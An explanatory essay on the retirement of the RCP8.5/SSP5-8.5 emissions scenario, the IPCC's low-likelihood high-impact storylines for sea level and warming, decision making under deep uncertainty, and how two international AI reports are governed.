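The highest emissions scenario was called RCP8.5 in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment and, in an updated form, SSP5-8.5 in the Sixth. It accounts for about half of all scenario mentions in those assessments' volumes on impacts, and it is the best evidence that climate assessments can overstate a danger. In April 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for climate models judged its emissions implausible and left it out of the set they are preparing for the Seventh Assessment. Some critics say it was never plausible.

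### How researchers built RCP8.5

To project future warming, climate modellers need figures for future greenhouse gases, air pollution and land use. The IPCC asked for new scenarios in 2007, but the researchers who took on the job had no time to start from scratch, as the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) recounts in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*. They worked backwards from four levels of radiative forcing in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. The researchers took a suitable scenario for each level from the published literature, so climate modellers could start their runs while others worked out which populations, incomes and technologies might lead to the same levels.

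RCP8.5 lay at about the 90th percentile of the published baseline scenarios, which assumed no climate policy. Around 40 scenarios reached a similar forcing, but most baselines ended the century with emissions closer to those of RCP6.0. The percentile depends on which scenarios modellers chose to write, so it is not a probability.

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) bases the pathway on a world where population reaches 12 billion by 2100 while incomes and technology improve slowly. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. After a century, the same output therefore takes about 65% more energy than it would have at the earlier rate. Total energy demand almost triples. Conventional oil and gas become scarce and low-carbon technology stays expensive, so the world turns to coal, and coal use rises almost tenfold.

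### From upper bound to "business as usual"

Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case". "Business as usual" can mean a future without climate policy or the future we should expect. RCP8.5 was business as usual only in the first sense, and even among scenarios without climate policy it was near the top of the range.

Many scientists and journalists presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on RCP8.5 and the three other pathways, says in *Factcheck* by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". But Roger Pielke Jr., in an Associated Press interview that he reproduces in *Not the Droids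 You are Looking For*, says people always presented it as where the world was headed without explicit climate policy.

### Coal and the emissions record

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the scenario required an unprecedented fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". Riahi and colleagues' own figure was higher. The scenario also assumed that the world would turn coal into liquid fuel for vehicles once oil ran short, and that coal plants would keep getting cheaper while the costs of solar, wind and nuclear power hardly improved.

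Riahi and colleagues had assumed that the cost of renewables would fall by less than 10% each time capacity doubled, an assumption that matters a great deal over a century. Ten doublings would cut the cost by about 65% if it fell by 10% each time, but by almost 90% if it fell by 20%, which would make it much harder for coal to compete.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made a narrower complaint in *Nature* in 2020, asking researchers to stop treating the worst-case emissions scenario as the most likely outcome. They argued that the worst case was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

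Defenders of RCP8.5 replied that real emissions had followed it. According to McSweeney and colleagues, global carbon dioxide emissions grew by 30% in the decade before the scenario came out and roughly tracked it until the early 2010s. Growth then slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to the 4.5-watt pathway. Some defenders pointed instead to cumulative emissions, which still matched RCP8.5, but a cumulative total can stay close to a pathway for years after annual emissions have left it. Neither comparison could show whether coal use would keep growing until 2100.

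A better defence is that an extreme scenario can be useful to climate modellers even if nobody expects it to happen. Schmidt gives two examples. The Sixth Assessment described the climate at 3 and 4 °C of warming by averaging results from models as they passed those temperatures, and in practice enough models reached them only under SSP5-8.5. Researchers also ran models of the Greenland ice sheet under RCP8.5 and found that none of the simulated ice sheets melted as fast as the real one. If an ice model responds too weakly to warming, exaggerating the warming may give a more realistic result.

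Pielke, commenting under Schmidt's post, agreed that extreme scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses, as did the IPCC. Its Working Group III wrote in 2022 that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" but could not be ruled out, in a passage quoted in *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank. The Working Group III report also said that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were not typical business-as-usual projections. The IPCC had therefore corrected the business-as-usual label four years before the scenario was withdrawn, but only after a great many impact studies had used the scenario.

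### The scenarios that replace it

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) organises the common simulations that the IPCC's authors rely on. For its seventh round, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed seven scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They write that the emissions of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

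The new High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments roll back their climate policies, cooperation fails and renewable costs stop falling, perhaps because materials for turbines and batteries run short. The Medium scenario keeps the policies that governments had put in place by 2025 and excludes unfulfilled pledges.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an explainer for Carbon Brief, ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

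| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | About 7,600 | 4.7 °C |
| High | About 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Very Low | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

The new highest scenario has half the cumulative emissions of the old one and 1.4 °C less warming. The old scenario's median warming of 4.7 °C is above the new scenario's entire 5–95% range. This is the first time in four generations of scenarios that the highest one has come down.

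All of the difference comes from emissions. Hausfather used 841 versions of the model, tuned to match the Sixth Assessment's range for climate sensitivity, so the climate's response is as uncertain as before. In a second comparison, SSP5-8.5 gave median warming of 4.6 °C, with a range of 3.5 to 6.2 °C. The top of that range is about a third above the median, as it is for the High scenario. The tail has shrunk in proportion to the warming, without any new knowledge of how strongly the climate responds.

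The designers also removed scenarios at the bottom of the range that were too optimistic. The old set included a pathway that kept warming to about 1.5 °C, but it required emissions to start falling in 2020, and they did not. Warming in the new Very Low scenario peaks at around 1.8 °C in mid-century.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also changed the kind of society assumed in the worst case. SSP5-8.5 described a rich, fast-growing world running on fossil fuels. The High scenario describes a world of resurgent nationalism, trade barriers and regional conflict, in which adapting to climate change is much harder. They found that either world could produce similarly high emissions, and preferred the second because it was more informative about impacts. In that world, 3.3 °C of warming may carry a greater risk of famine or state failure than the drop in projected temperature suggests.

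### What the word "implausible" leaves open

Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible. They say this is a subjective judgment and that the future could fall outside their range. They expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios between them, but they assign no probability to any of the seven and do not intend Medium as the most likely.

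Their judgment also assumes, unrealistically, that climate change does no damage to farming, energy use or economic growth in any of the seven scenarios. The scenarios leave out this damage because other researchers will use them to calculate it, and would count it twice if it were already included. But the assumption matters most for High, the scenario that people will consult about catastrophe. It means that High is plausible only for a world that warms by more than 3 °C without such damage. Real damage could lower emissions by shrinking the economy or pushing governments to act, but it could also make the cooperation needed to cut emissions harder.

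The choice of 2100 as an end date also matters, because much of the extreme warming has moved into the next century, when some people born in the coming decades will still be alive. In the Medium scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C is about 3% by 2100, but Hausfather puts it at one in four by 2150, because the world keeps warming for as long as it emits carbon dioxide. In the High scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is about 60%, and the chance of passing 5 °C is 20%. Schmidt notes that High reaches 8.5 watts per square metre only about 20 years after RCP8.5 does.

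The World Climate Research Programme, which runs CMIP, says in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still reach 4 °C even before 2100, because the climate's response is uncertain. Part of that uncertainty is how much carbon the land and oceans will keep absorbing. In earlier rounds, every model used the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the projected warming did not include this uncertainty. In most of the new simulations, each model will start from emissions and calculate its own concentration, so projections for a given pathway may vary more than before.

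### Progress, or a scenario that was never plausible

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had not admitted this, and McSweeney and colleagues point out that it neither develops nor owns the scenarios. The magazine Eos reported that dropping the scenario was neither new nor controversial among scientists. Scientists do disagree about how much credit climate policy deserves.

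Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 had been plausible in 2010 and that the world had since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues give a more modest account. They estimate that real progress has lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.7 °C, from about 3.5 °C, the average of the no-policy scenarios in the Sixth Assessment's database, to 2.8 °C in a preliminary version of the Medium scenario. Measured from RCP8.5, the fall would be 1.7 °C, but about 1 °C of that comes from starting at a scenario that was never likely.

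They stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The database appeared in 2022 and already reflects some of the fall in clean energy prices, which would make the 0.7 °C figure too low. The warming estimate from Climate Action Tracker, which projects the effect of government policies, fell from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026, a slightly larger drop.

Pielke argues in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that the scenario was implausible from the start because it needed five times the world's proven coal reserves. By analogy, he writes, his son grew a foot between the ages of 12 and 16 and at that rate would have been nine feet tall at 28, but it would be silly to credit the doctor's advice on diet and sleep for preventing this. The clean-energy analyst Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, also thinks the scenario was wildly implausible,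 so this view is not limited to people who want less climate policy.

The analogy is an objection to Smith's remark. It is a much weaker objection to the estimate of 0.7 °C, which starts from the average no-policy scenario rather than the worst-case one.

Pielke's argument about solar power is stronger. He argues that its cost had been falling for fifty years and that RCP8.5 depended on that trend slowing. Hausfather and colleagues answer that governments helped cause the fall, through American research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. Both arguments can be right, because policy may have made solar power cheap, and a modeller in 2011 could still have seen the trend and expected it to continue.

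Whether the scenario was implausible in 2011 depends on the test. Pielke (2022) and his co-authors called a scenario plausible if its emissions growth fitted observations and the International Energy Agency's near-term projections. RCP8.5 would have passed the first half of that test when it came out, since emissions were then tracking it. Coal reserves are a stronger objection, but not a decisive one, because they include only what companies can extract at current prices and with current technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that even the new High scenario assumes the burning of considerably more fossil fuel than current reserves, which they consider possible because total resources are much larger. Pielke takes this as a sign that the designers have kept the same mistaken theory about coal.

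### Does the IPCC exaggerate?

Pielke also argues more broadly that the IPCC and the media push climate science towards extremes. His *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* relies on a preprint by Galiani and co-authors, who used three language models to assess about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. Some pairs compared the IPCC's Technical Summaries with its Summaries for Policymakers, and others compared IPCC summaries with newspaper articles. The models scored each pair from −2 to +2 according to whether the second version stressed the milder or the more severe end of the stated range. In all six assessments, the Summary for Policymakers was scored as more severe than the Technical Summary, by 4 to 13% of the maximum possible shift. Newspapers added another 5 to 9%.

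A shift of 13% is about a quarter of a point on that scale, equivalent to one claim in four moving up a single step. Pielke is wrong to say that this refutes the thesis that scientists err on the side of least drama, because the two concern different stages. Brysse and colleagues argued that the underlying projections were too mild compared with what happened. Galiani and co-authors used the Technical Summary as their baseline, so they could not detect any caution already in it. A summary can highlight the top of a range that is itself too low. The largest shift was in the Fourth Assessment, which left faster ice flow out of its sea level range.

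Stressing the upper end is not always a distortion, since most of the expected loss may lie there. But the finding, if it holds up, counts against the idea that government approval makes the summaries understate severe results overall.

The charge is stronger on scenarios. The IPCC doesn't write them, but its authors decide which results to feature, and many studies used the highest scenario. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, called this a failure of self-correction in science. Schmidt replies that updating scenarios is routine and that the criticism came many years after modellers had finished their runs. His own dates don't quite support the second claim, since he puts the runs for the Sixth Assessment at about 2016 to 2019, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their criticism in 2017. He concedes that a decade between updates is far too long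 and would like them every year.

His best answer to Pielke resembles Kemp and colleagues' point that lower emissions could still lead to a very hot world, so studies of such a world remain useful. But any statements in those studies about how likely that world is, or when it will arrive, become wrong. A city that planned for the RCP8.5 sea level of 2100 as its central case was badly advised, even if the ice modelling was excellent.

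### Why there is no overall probability

Someone who wants to know the chance of 4 °C will not find it in an IPCC report. To calculate it, one would multiply the probability of each emissions pathway by the chance of 4 °C on that pathway, and add up the results:

P(above 4 °C) = Σ P(pathway) × P(above 4 °C on that pathway)

The IPCC's ranges supply the last term, but its reports give no probabilities for the pathways. Scientists can estimate climate sensitivity from evidence because it is a property of the planet, but emissions depend on people's decisions, including those of the governments that read the reports. Forecasting those decisions could change them. The IPCC therefore treats emissions pathways as options and shows what each would lead to. The 2011 set has an even number of pathways so that none would look like the central forecast.

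Some researchers have published probabilities for future emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider such work valuable but decline to assign probabilities themselves, because doing so requires subjective judgments that are not widely shared. A calculation with invented weights shows that such judgments are hard to avoid. The calculation uses Hausfather's figures for 2150 and assumes that pathways below Medium have almost no chance of passing 4 °C.

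| Weight on High | Weight on Medium | Weight on lower pathways | Chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 70% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 27% |

The answer triples without any change in the climate science. The IPCC can reasonably decline to pick one row. But treating emissions as a choice suits a climate negotiator better than an engineer designing a sea wall, who cannot control what the world emits but must plan for it. Given no probabilities, such users have made up their own. Schmidt says that banks and consultants mistook scenarios for predictions, and that adaptation planners often assumed a specific pathway was the most likely one. Pielke complains that readers mistake the spread between the lowest and highest scenarios for a probability range. Publishing several rows of such a table, with the weights shown, would at least let them see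 what they were assuming.

It would also show how little RCP8.5 adds to the totals. Giving the old scenario a weight of 1% could raise any of them by at most one percentage point. In the middle row, 15 of the 18 points come from the Medium scenario, in which governments keep the policies they had in 2025.

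## The Sixth Assessment's low-likelihood, high-impact storylines

The IPCC gives no probabilities for emissions pathways because those depend on human choices. It also gives none for some extreme responses of the climate itself, such as a rapid loss of Antarctic ice, because scientists do not understand the physics well enough. The Fourth Assessment left that rapid ice loss out of its numbers. The Sixth Assessment described a few extremes as storylines, which are step-by-step physical accounts of how something could happen, and presented them alongside the ordinary ranges. The preface to its 2021 physical science volume lists storylines and low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes among the key new topics.

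### From likelihood to risk

Earlier assessments concentrated on the likely range of future change. In its 2021 chapter on future global climate, the IPCC attributes this partly to how modellers compare their results. Research groups submit the models they have, and nobody selects models to find the highest and lowest physically possible changes.

In 2018, the climate scientist Rowan Sutton objected to climate assessments' focus on the likely range of outcomes. Risk depends on both how likely an outcome is and how much harm it would do, so an assessment that keeps to the likely range may miss the changes that carry the most risk. Sutton suggested that assessors also describe physically plausible, high-impact scenarios, and the Sixth Assessment adopted this approach for extreme warming.

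The storyline method owes most to Theodore Shepherd, an atmospheric scientist. Shepherd and colleagues define a storyline as a "physically self-consistent unfolding of past events, or of plausible future events or pathways", a definition the IPCC quotes in its opening chapter. Self-consistency rules out, for example, a rainfall map that takes the wettest result for each place from a different model, because no single climate could produce that map.

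A physical storyline describes what the climate does, but the IPCC had already used "storyline" in another sense. Since 2000, its scenario storylines have described the populations, technologies and politics of future societies, and modellers have used them to work out emissions.

To build a storyline, scientists choose an outcome, set out a chain of physical events that could lead to it and describe what would follow. They do not estimate the chain's probability. Shepherd argues for this approach on the grounds that averaging over many possible futures can hide the course of any one of them.

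The Sixth Assessment defines low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those "whose probability of occurrence is low or not well known" but which could do great harm to society and ecosystems. The label therefore covers both outcomes that scientists have judged improbable and outcomes whose probability they do not know. The version of the opening chapter that governments received before the approval session described such events as having a low likelihood. On 6 August 2021 the IPCC listed the edits needed to bring that chapter into line with the approved Summary for Policymakers, and one of them replaced the chapter's definition with the wider one. It is unclear who proposed the wording.

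### Sea level rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100

The Fifth Assessment gave planners little help with extreme sea level rise beyond its limit of "several tenths of a metre". Stammer (2019) points out that users had to interpret this phrase for themselves.

The Sixth Assessment's sea level chapter again limits the likely range to processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence, and adds a storyline for the others.

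The storyline starts from strong warming. In Antarctica, meltwater on the surface and warmer seawater below break up the floating ice shelves earlier than models predict. The shelves in front of Thwaites and Pine Island, two large West Antarctic glaciers, could disintegrate this century. The glaciers would then retreat through the instabilities described in the section on ice, and they might also slide over their beds more easily than in most models.

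Two feedbacks could speed up the loss. Fresh meltwater floats on the sea and reduces mixing, which can leave warmer water in contact with the remaining shelves. The same layering could allow more sea ice to form, so less moisture would reach the continent and less snow would fall to replace the lost ice.

Greenland would also add to sea-level rise. Changes in the winds could bring more summers like that of 2019, when the ice sheet lost at least 500 billion tonnes of ice, a record. Meltwater, dirt and algae could darken the surface, making it absorb more sunlight.

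All these processes depend strongly on global temperature, so they would tend to occur together. Sea level could rise far above the likely range if one or two of the Antarctic processes reached the top of their plausible ranges, or if several processes made moderate contributions. The evidence for one Antarctic process, the collapse of ice cliffs, has weakened since 2021. Without it, the storyline would be less extreme but still possible, because moderate contributions from the other processes could combine.

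| Year | Likely range under SSP5-8.5 | Storyline under SSP5-8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.63–1.01 m | Approaching 2 m |
| 2150 | 0.98–1.88 m | Approaching 5 m |

The storyline is more tied to probabilities than the definition suggests. The chapter's sea-level projections for 2100 that include the poorly understood ice processes reach 1.6 metres at the 83rd percentile and 2.3 metres at the 95th. The higher figure reflects Bamber and colleagues' 2019 survey of ice-sheet experts. The chapter rates these projections as low confidence, so the 83rd percentile does not mean a 17% chance of more than 1.6 metres. The storyline's "approaching 2 m" is not a physical maximum either.

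The chapter also says that the main uncertainty about a very high sea level is when, rather than whether, it will arrive. It concludes with high confidence that the sea will eventually pass the top of the likely range for 2100, about a metre, in any scenario with further warming, though this could take centuries or millennia. "Low-likelihood" therefore applies, at most, to when the sea reaches that level.

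Scientists can also use a storyline to decide what to monitor, because it lists the steps leading to the outcome. The chapter identifies Thwaites Glacier as the best place to look for early signs. At its present rate of retreat, the glacier would reach a zone of deeper bedrock in about 30 years, and warning signals might be visible within the next few decades.

### Warming above the very likely range

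The IPCC's storylines of extreme warming describe what the world would look like at or above the top of the very likely warming range for a given emissions scenario. The IPCC left out storylines of unusually low warming, although the bottom of the model range is as likely as the top, because it wanted to concentrate on the highest risks.

The chain of physical events begins with a climate sensitivity near or above 5 °C. This requires much the same combination of conditions that Sherwood and colleagues had listed for very high sensitivity. Each condition is rated unlikely or very unlikely.

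| Warming in 2081–2100 above 1850–1900 | SSP1-2.6 (low emissions) | SSP5-8.5 (very high emissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.8 °C | 4.4 °C |
| Top of the very likely range | 2.4 °C | 5.7 °C |

The low-emissions column may be the more useful one for governments, because it shows that warming could end up well above 2 °C even if emissions were cut enough to expect less than that. With very high emissions, the storyline adds 1 to 3 °C to the best estimate over most land. Amazonia and much of the land outside the tropics would be more than 6 °C warmer than in 1995–2014, and large parts of the Arctic would be more than 10 °C warmer. Annual rainfall would increase by more than 30% in many regions north of 50° N, while Mediterranean rainfall could fall by more than 30% in some seasons.

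The Sixth Assessment maps the temperatures in these storylines in two ways. One method scales up the average pattern of all the models, and the other averages the five models whose global warming was closest to the top of the range. For very high emissions the two maps agree fairly well, but they disagree on whether the tropics or the higher latitudes would exceed the best estimate by more. For low emissions they differ more, and the five-model average shows a larger area of cooling in the North Atlantic. So the regional detail, which most planners need, is less certain than the global figure.

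Some models project warming above the very likely range. In this more extreme storyline, parts of Amazonia warm by more than 8 °C under very high emissions. These models all tend to overestimate the warming observed so far, which is a reason to doubt them, but some represent several aspects of today's climate well.

Unlike the sea level storyline, the high-warming storyline comes with a probability. The Sixth Assessment calls warming above the very likely range "by definition extremely unlikely", which in IPCC terms means a chance of at most 5%. Scientists could set that limit because several lines of evidence constrain climate sensitivity, whereas they have few observations of anything like a rapid loss of Antarctic ice. The limit also assumes that the world follows the given scenario.

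### What governments kept

Governments kept both storylines during line-by-line approval, though in different forms. They approved a headline statement that low-likelihood outcomes, including ice-sheet collapse and warming well above the very likely range, "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment".

The IPCC's Summary for Policymakers gives the sea level figures of 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 directly after the likely ranges, with the emissions scenario, a low confidence rating and the reason, deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. The Summary's main figure of future change also shows the storyline as a dashed curve, which the caption distinguishes from the likely range. The curve is prominent, unlike the extra allowance for faster ice flow in the 2007 Summary. The IPCC's Synthesis Report of 2023 repeats the curve and labels it a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline.

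But the curve shows only the 83rd percentile of the projections that include the uncertain ice processes. The 95th percentile, 2.3 metres, is in the chapter but not in the summary for policymakers. The same is true of most of the physical explanation, including Thwaites and the signs to watch for.

The high-warming storyline lost more detail between the chapter and the Summary. The Summary states that if warming exceeds the very likely range, heatwaves and heavy rain would also exceed their very likely ranges, and that this could happen even with low emissions. It gives no figures there, and although it gives the top of each range elsewhere, it omits the chapter's finding that a low-emissions world could end up well above 2 °C instead of well below it. The maps appear in the Technical Summary, as the IPCC's *Box TS.3, Figure 1*, but not in the Summary, which far more people read.

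None of this shows that governments removed anything. The scientists who draft the Summary have to choose a few findings from a very long report, so they may never have included the maps. Governments did approve a frightening, low-confidence number, which counts against the idea that line-by-line approval always filters out tail risks.

The Summary also states with high confidence that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes become more probable as the world warms. Scientists can know this without knowing how probable the outcomes are or how much warming raises their probability. Knowing that the risk rises may be enough for a government deciding whether to cut emissions, but an engineer designing a sea wall also needs to know how large the risk is.

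### Planning without a probability

Suppose a city can build a sea wall that costs 60 and protects against 1 metre of sea level rise, or one that costs 100 and protects against 2 metres. If the sea rises above the lower wall, the flood damage will cost 1,000. Ignoring interest, the higher wall is worth the extra 40 if the chance of a rise between 1 and 2 metres is more than 4%.

The city cannot tell from the storyline whether the chance is above 4%. The likely range helps only a little. According to the IPCC, the chance that the sea will rise above that range could be as high as 16%, so either wall could be defensible, depending on the exact figure.

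Now suppose the city can raise the lower wall later for another 50. Building high from the start then pays only if the chance of needing the extra height is above 80%. That is far above the range, so the city should build low, keep the option of adding to the wall, and monitor the ice. It can decide this without knowing whether the chance of extreme sea level rise is 1% or 15%.

Specialists call this kind of reasoning decision making under deep uncertainty. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts it with predicting first and then acting on the prediction, which rewards advisers for sounding more certain than they are. One method starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which the plan would fail, such as a sea level 1 metre higher. Planners then ask how soon those conditions could arise, what they could do next and how long that would take. Regional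 flood managers in New Zealand and the Dutch national government have planned this way.

A sea level storyline suits this method well because it provides a severe but physically coherent test. The Sixth Assessment's volume on impacts used the high-end projections to test ways of protecting coasts. Besides projecting how much rise to expect by a given year, the physical science volume showed when a given rise might occur, which is more useful to a city that needs 20 years to strengthen its defences.

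But flexible plans have limits. The city can raise its wall later only if the warning comes early enough, and nobody knows how early rapid ice-sheet loss could be detected. Some decisions, such as where to put a power station or a new town, are also hard to reverse. Planners still need the missing probability for these decisions and will have to guess it themselves.

The high-warming storyline's probability has a stated upper limit of 5%, but even that may be too vague. Chances of 1% and 5% both count as "extremely unlikely", yet for an outcome with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 1 at a 1% chance and 5 at a 5% chance. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* similarly notes that flood managers might respond very differently to a 1% chance of extreme rainfall than to a 5% chance.

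The label "low-likelihood" can also mislead readers. Scientists had concluded that they could not estimate the probability of an ice-sheet collapse, but the label sounds as if they had estimated it and found it to be small. The Summary's headline statement makes this misreading easy because it lists ice-sheet collapse with extreme warming under the words "low-likelihood outcomes". The definition, which explains that the probability might be unknown, is in a footnote. The opening chapter's earlier wording suggests that even some IPCC authors thought these events were improbable.

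The storylines also leave out most of the resulting harm. They describe changes in ice, temperature and rain, but not what would happen to food supplies or governments if the Mediterranean lost a third of its rain. They therefore address part of Kemp and colleagues' complaint about neglected catastrophes, but not the larger part, which concerns how physical changes could lead to mass deaths.

### The storylines without SSP5-8.5

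The Summary's figures of 2 and 5 metres assume emissions that scenario designers in 2026 judged implausible. This affects one of the two storylines more than the other.

The high-warming storyline is easy to adapt because it depends on how strongly the climate responds and can start from any emissions scenario. The upper ends of Hausfather's ranges for the new scenarios already provide the starting points. The extreme is milder than before, but readers can see it in those ranges.

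In the sea level storyline, 25% less warming does not mean 25% less sea level rise, because an ice sheet may lose little ice up to some level of warming and then a great deal. The old figures also depend on how fast the world warms, since the storyline has to unfold by 2100. To update them, researchers would have to rerun the ice models and question the experts again using the new scenarios. Until they do, planners should use 2 metres by 2100 to test what a plan could survive, not as a forecast for any pathway the world is expected to follow.

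The physical process behind the storyline could still begin, though. In its chapter on future climate, the IPCC judges that projections of West Antarctic ice loss and sea level become deeply uncertain once warming exceeds 3 °C. Median warming in the High scenario passes that level by 2100, and the Medium scenario passes it if the climate is somewhat more sensitive than the best estimate. The world would spend less time at very high temperatures than under SSP5-8.5, which makes 2 metres of sea level rise by 2100 harder to reach.

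Sea level rise over the longer term depends even less on the abandoned scenario. The IPCC estimates, with low confidence, that the sea will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2 °C. A coastal city will therefore probably have to adapt to a 2-metre rise eventually. With SSP5-8.5 withdrawn, it looks more likely to have several centuries to do so.

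The IPCC could have avoided some of this trouble by also giving storyline figures for a less extreme scenario in the Summary. Tying the most uncertain ice processes to the highest emissions made the number striking but also easy to dismiss. Critics of SSP5-8.5 can now reject the whole sentence even though only its emissions scenario is out of date.

### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

In 2023 a group of climate and risk researchers proposed a standard toolkit for extreme climate risks and asked the IPCC for a focused assessment of those risks. For each dangerous outcome, scientists would prepare a storyline of how the climate could get there, a second storyline of the impacts, a list of early warning signs, and a monitoring system to detect them. The researchers thought that no single worst-case scenario could serve everyone. A coastal planner in western Europe has to consider both Antarctic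 ice and the Atlantic circulation. An inland farmer could largely ignore the ice but might be ruined by the cold and drought that a collapse of the circulation would bring.

*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) likewise urges the Seventh Assessment to make more use of such methods. In the Sixth, researchers mostly used a few standard scenarios in their studies. They could instead simulate many futures and then identify the conditions in which a particular policy fails. This would let users choose the extremes that matter to them, but it would make the report more complicated.

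The IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme held a workshop on high-impact events and tipping points in Paris from 26 to 28 November 2025. The proceedings, attached to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), give the participants' views and not the IPCC's. Participants agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it low. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" for events whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severe on a regional to global scale. The term covers slow changes, such as thawing permafrost, as well as sudden ones.

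The new name removes the misleading word, but the proposed definition may be too narrow. It covers only events whose probability is poorly known, so it would seem to exclude a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, which scientists have judged improbable. Such an outcome still carries a large risk, and the report would have to cover it elsewhere. Two labels, one for known small probabilities and one for unknown ones, would be clearer than either version.

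The workshop's advice on content goes well beyond the two storylines of 2021. Participants suggested that authors compare worlds with and without a given tipping point, such as dieback of the Amazon rainforest. They wanted storylines to follow a physical change through its effects on farming or health, then the knock-on effects in other sectors, and finally what people could do about them. They also asked authors to look for information about probabilities in large sets of model runs, where one run may tip by chance while others do not. Storylines would be used where no probability can be estimated, but would not replace the search for one.

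In the Seventh Assessment's outline, governments have for the first time given these subjects their own chapter in the physical science volume. The chapter's title begins "Abrupt changes, low-likelihood high impact events and critical thresholds", which keeps the phrase the workshop wanted to drop. Kemp and colleagues had asked for a special report on catastrophic climate change, but the special report now in preparation is about cities.

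The chapter's authors met other IPCC authors in Paris the week after the workshop, and rough first drafts of the volume's ten chapters existed by February 2026. A separate World Climate Research Programme assessment of high-impact events is expected to give the chapter's authors more literature to draw on.

Workshop participants suggested that the chapters on regional change and extremes cover simultaneous heat and drought in several major farming regions, which could cause a worldwide food shortage, and that the volume on impacts cover the consequences. This division matches the authors' expertise, but it could again separate the physical event from the famine it might cause. The participants recognized this and asked the working groups to develop some storylines together.

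## How two international AI reports treat catastrophic outcomes

Governments now support joint scientific reports on artificial intelligence (AI) as well as on climate. The International AI Safety Report covers the dangers of the most capable AI systems, while the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also covers benefits and social effects. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Governments do not approve either report line by line, so both show how experts describe a possible catastrophe when government delegates cannot remove sentences.

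Both reports focus on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many different tasks. Much of the concern in them is about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

### Who writes them and who can change the text

In November 2023, countries at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support the Safety Report. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out the following May with 75 contributors. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 100.

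Governments nominate the report's advisory panel but not its writers. The panel for the 2026 edition had one representative each from 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The United States had a representative for the first two versions but not for this one. The nominees gave "technical feedback only". Comments on the draft also came from researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers decided which comments to accept.

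The British government helps run the secretariat, and according to Bengio, it agreed that the scientists should have complete independence. But the 2026 edition's account of its process does not explain who picks the writers or describe anything like the IPCC's published comments and replies. An outsider therefore cannot easily find out whether a company or a government's nominee objected to a passage or whether the writers softened it.

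The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel by resolution in 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its members and the Assembly appoints them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, lists 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and include citizens of the United States, China and Russia. The panel had full discretion over the content, and the report does not represent the views of the UN or of any government. Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel fully independent at the launch, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

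| | IPCC Summary for Policymakers | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' say in the wording | Approve every line | Nominees comment; writers decide | None |
| Responsibility for the text | Authors and governments together | The chair | The 40 members |
| Handling of disagreement | Compromise, deletion or a footnote | "Some experts" and "others", with references | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
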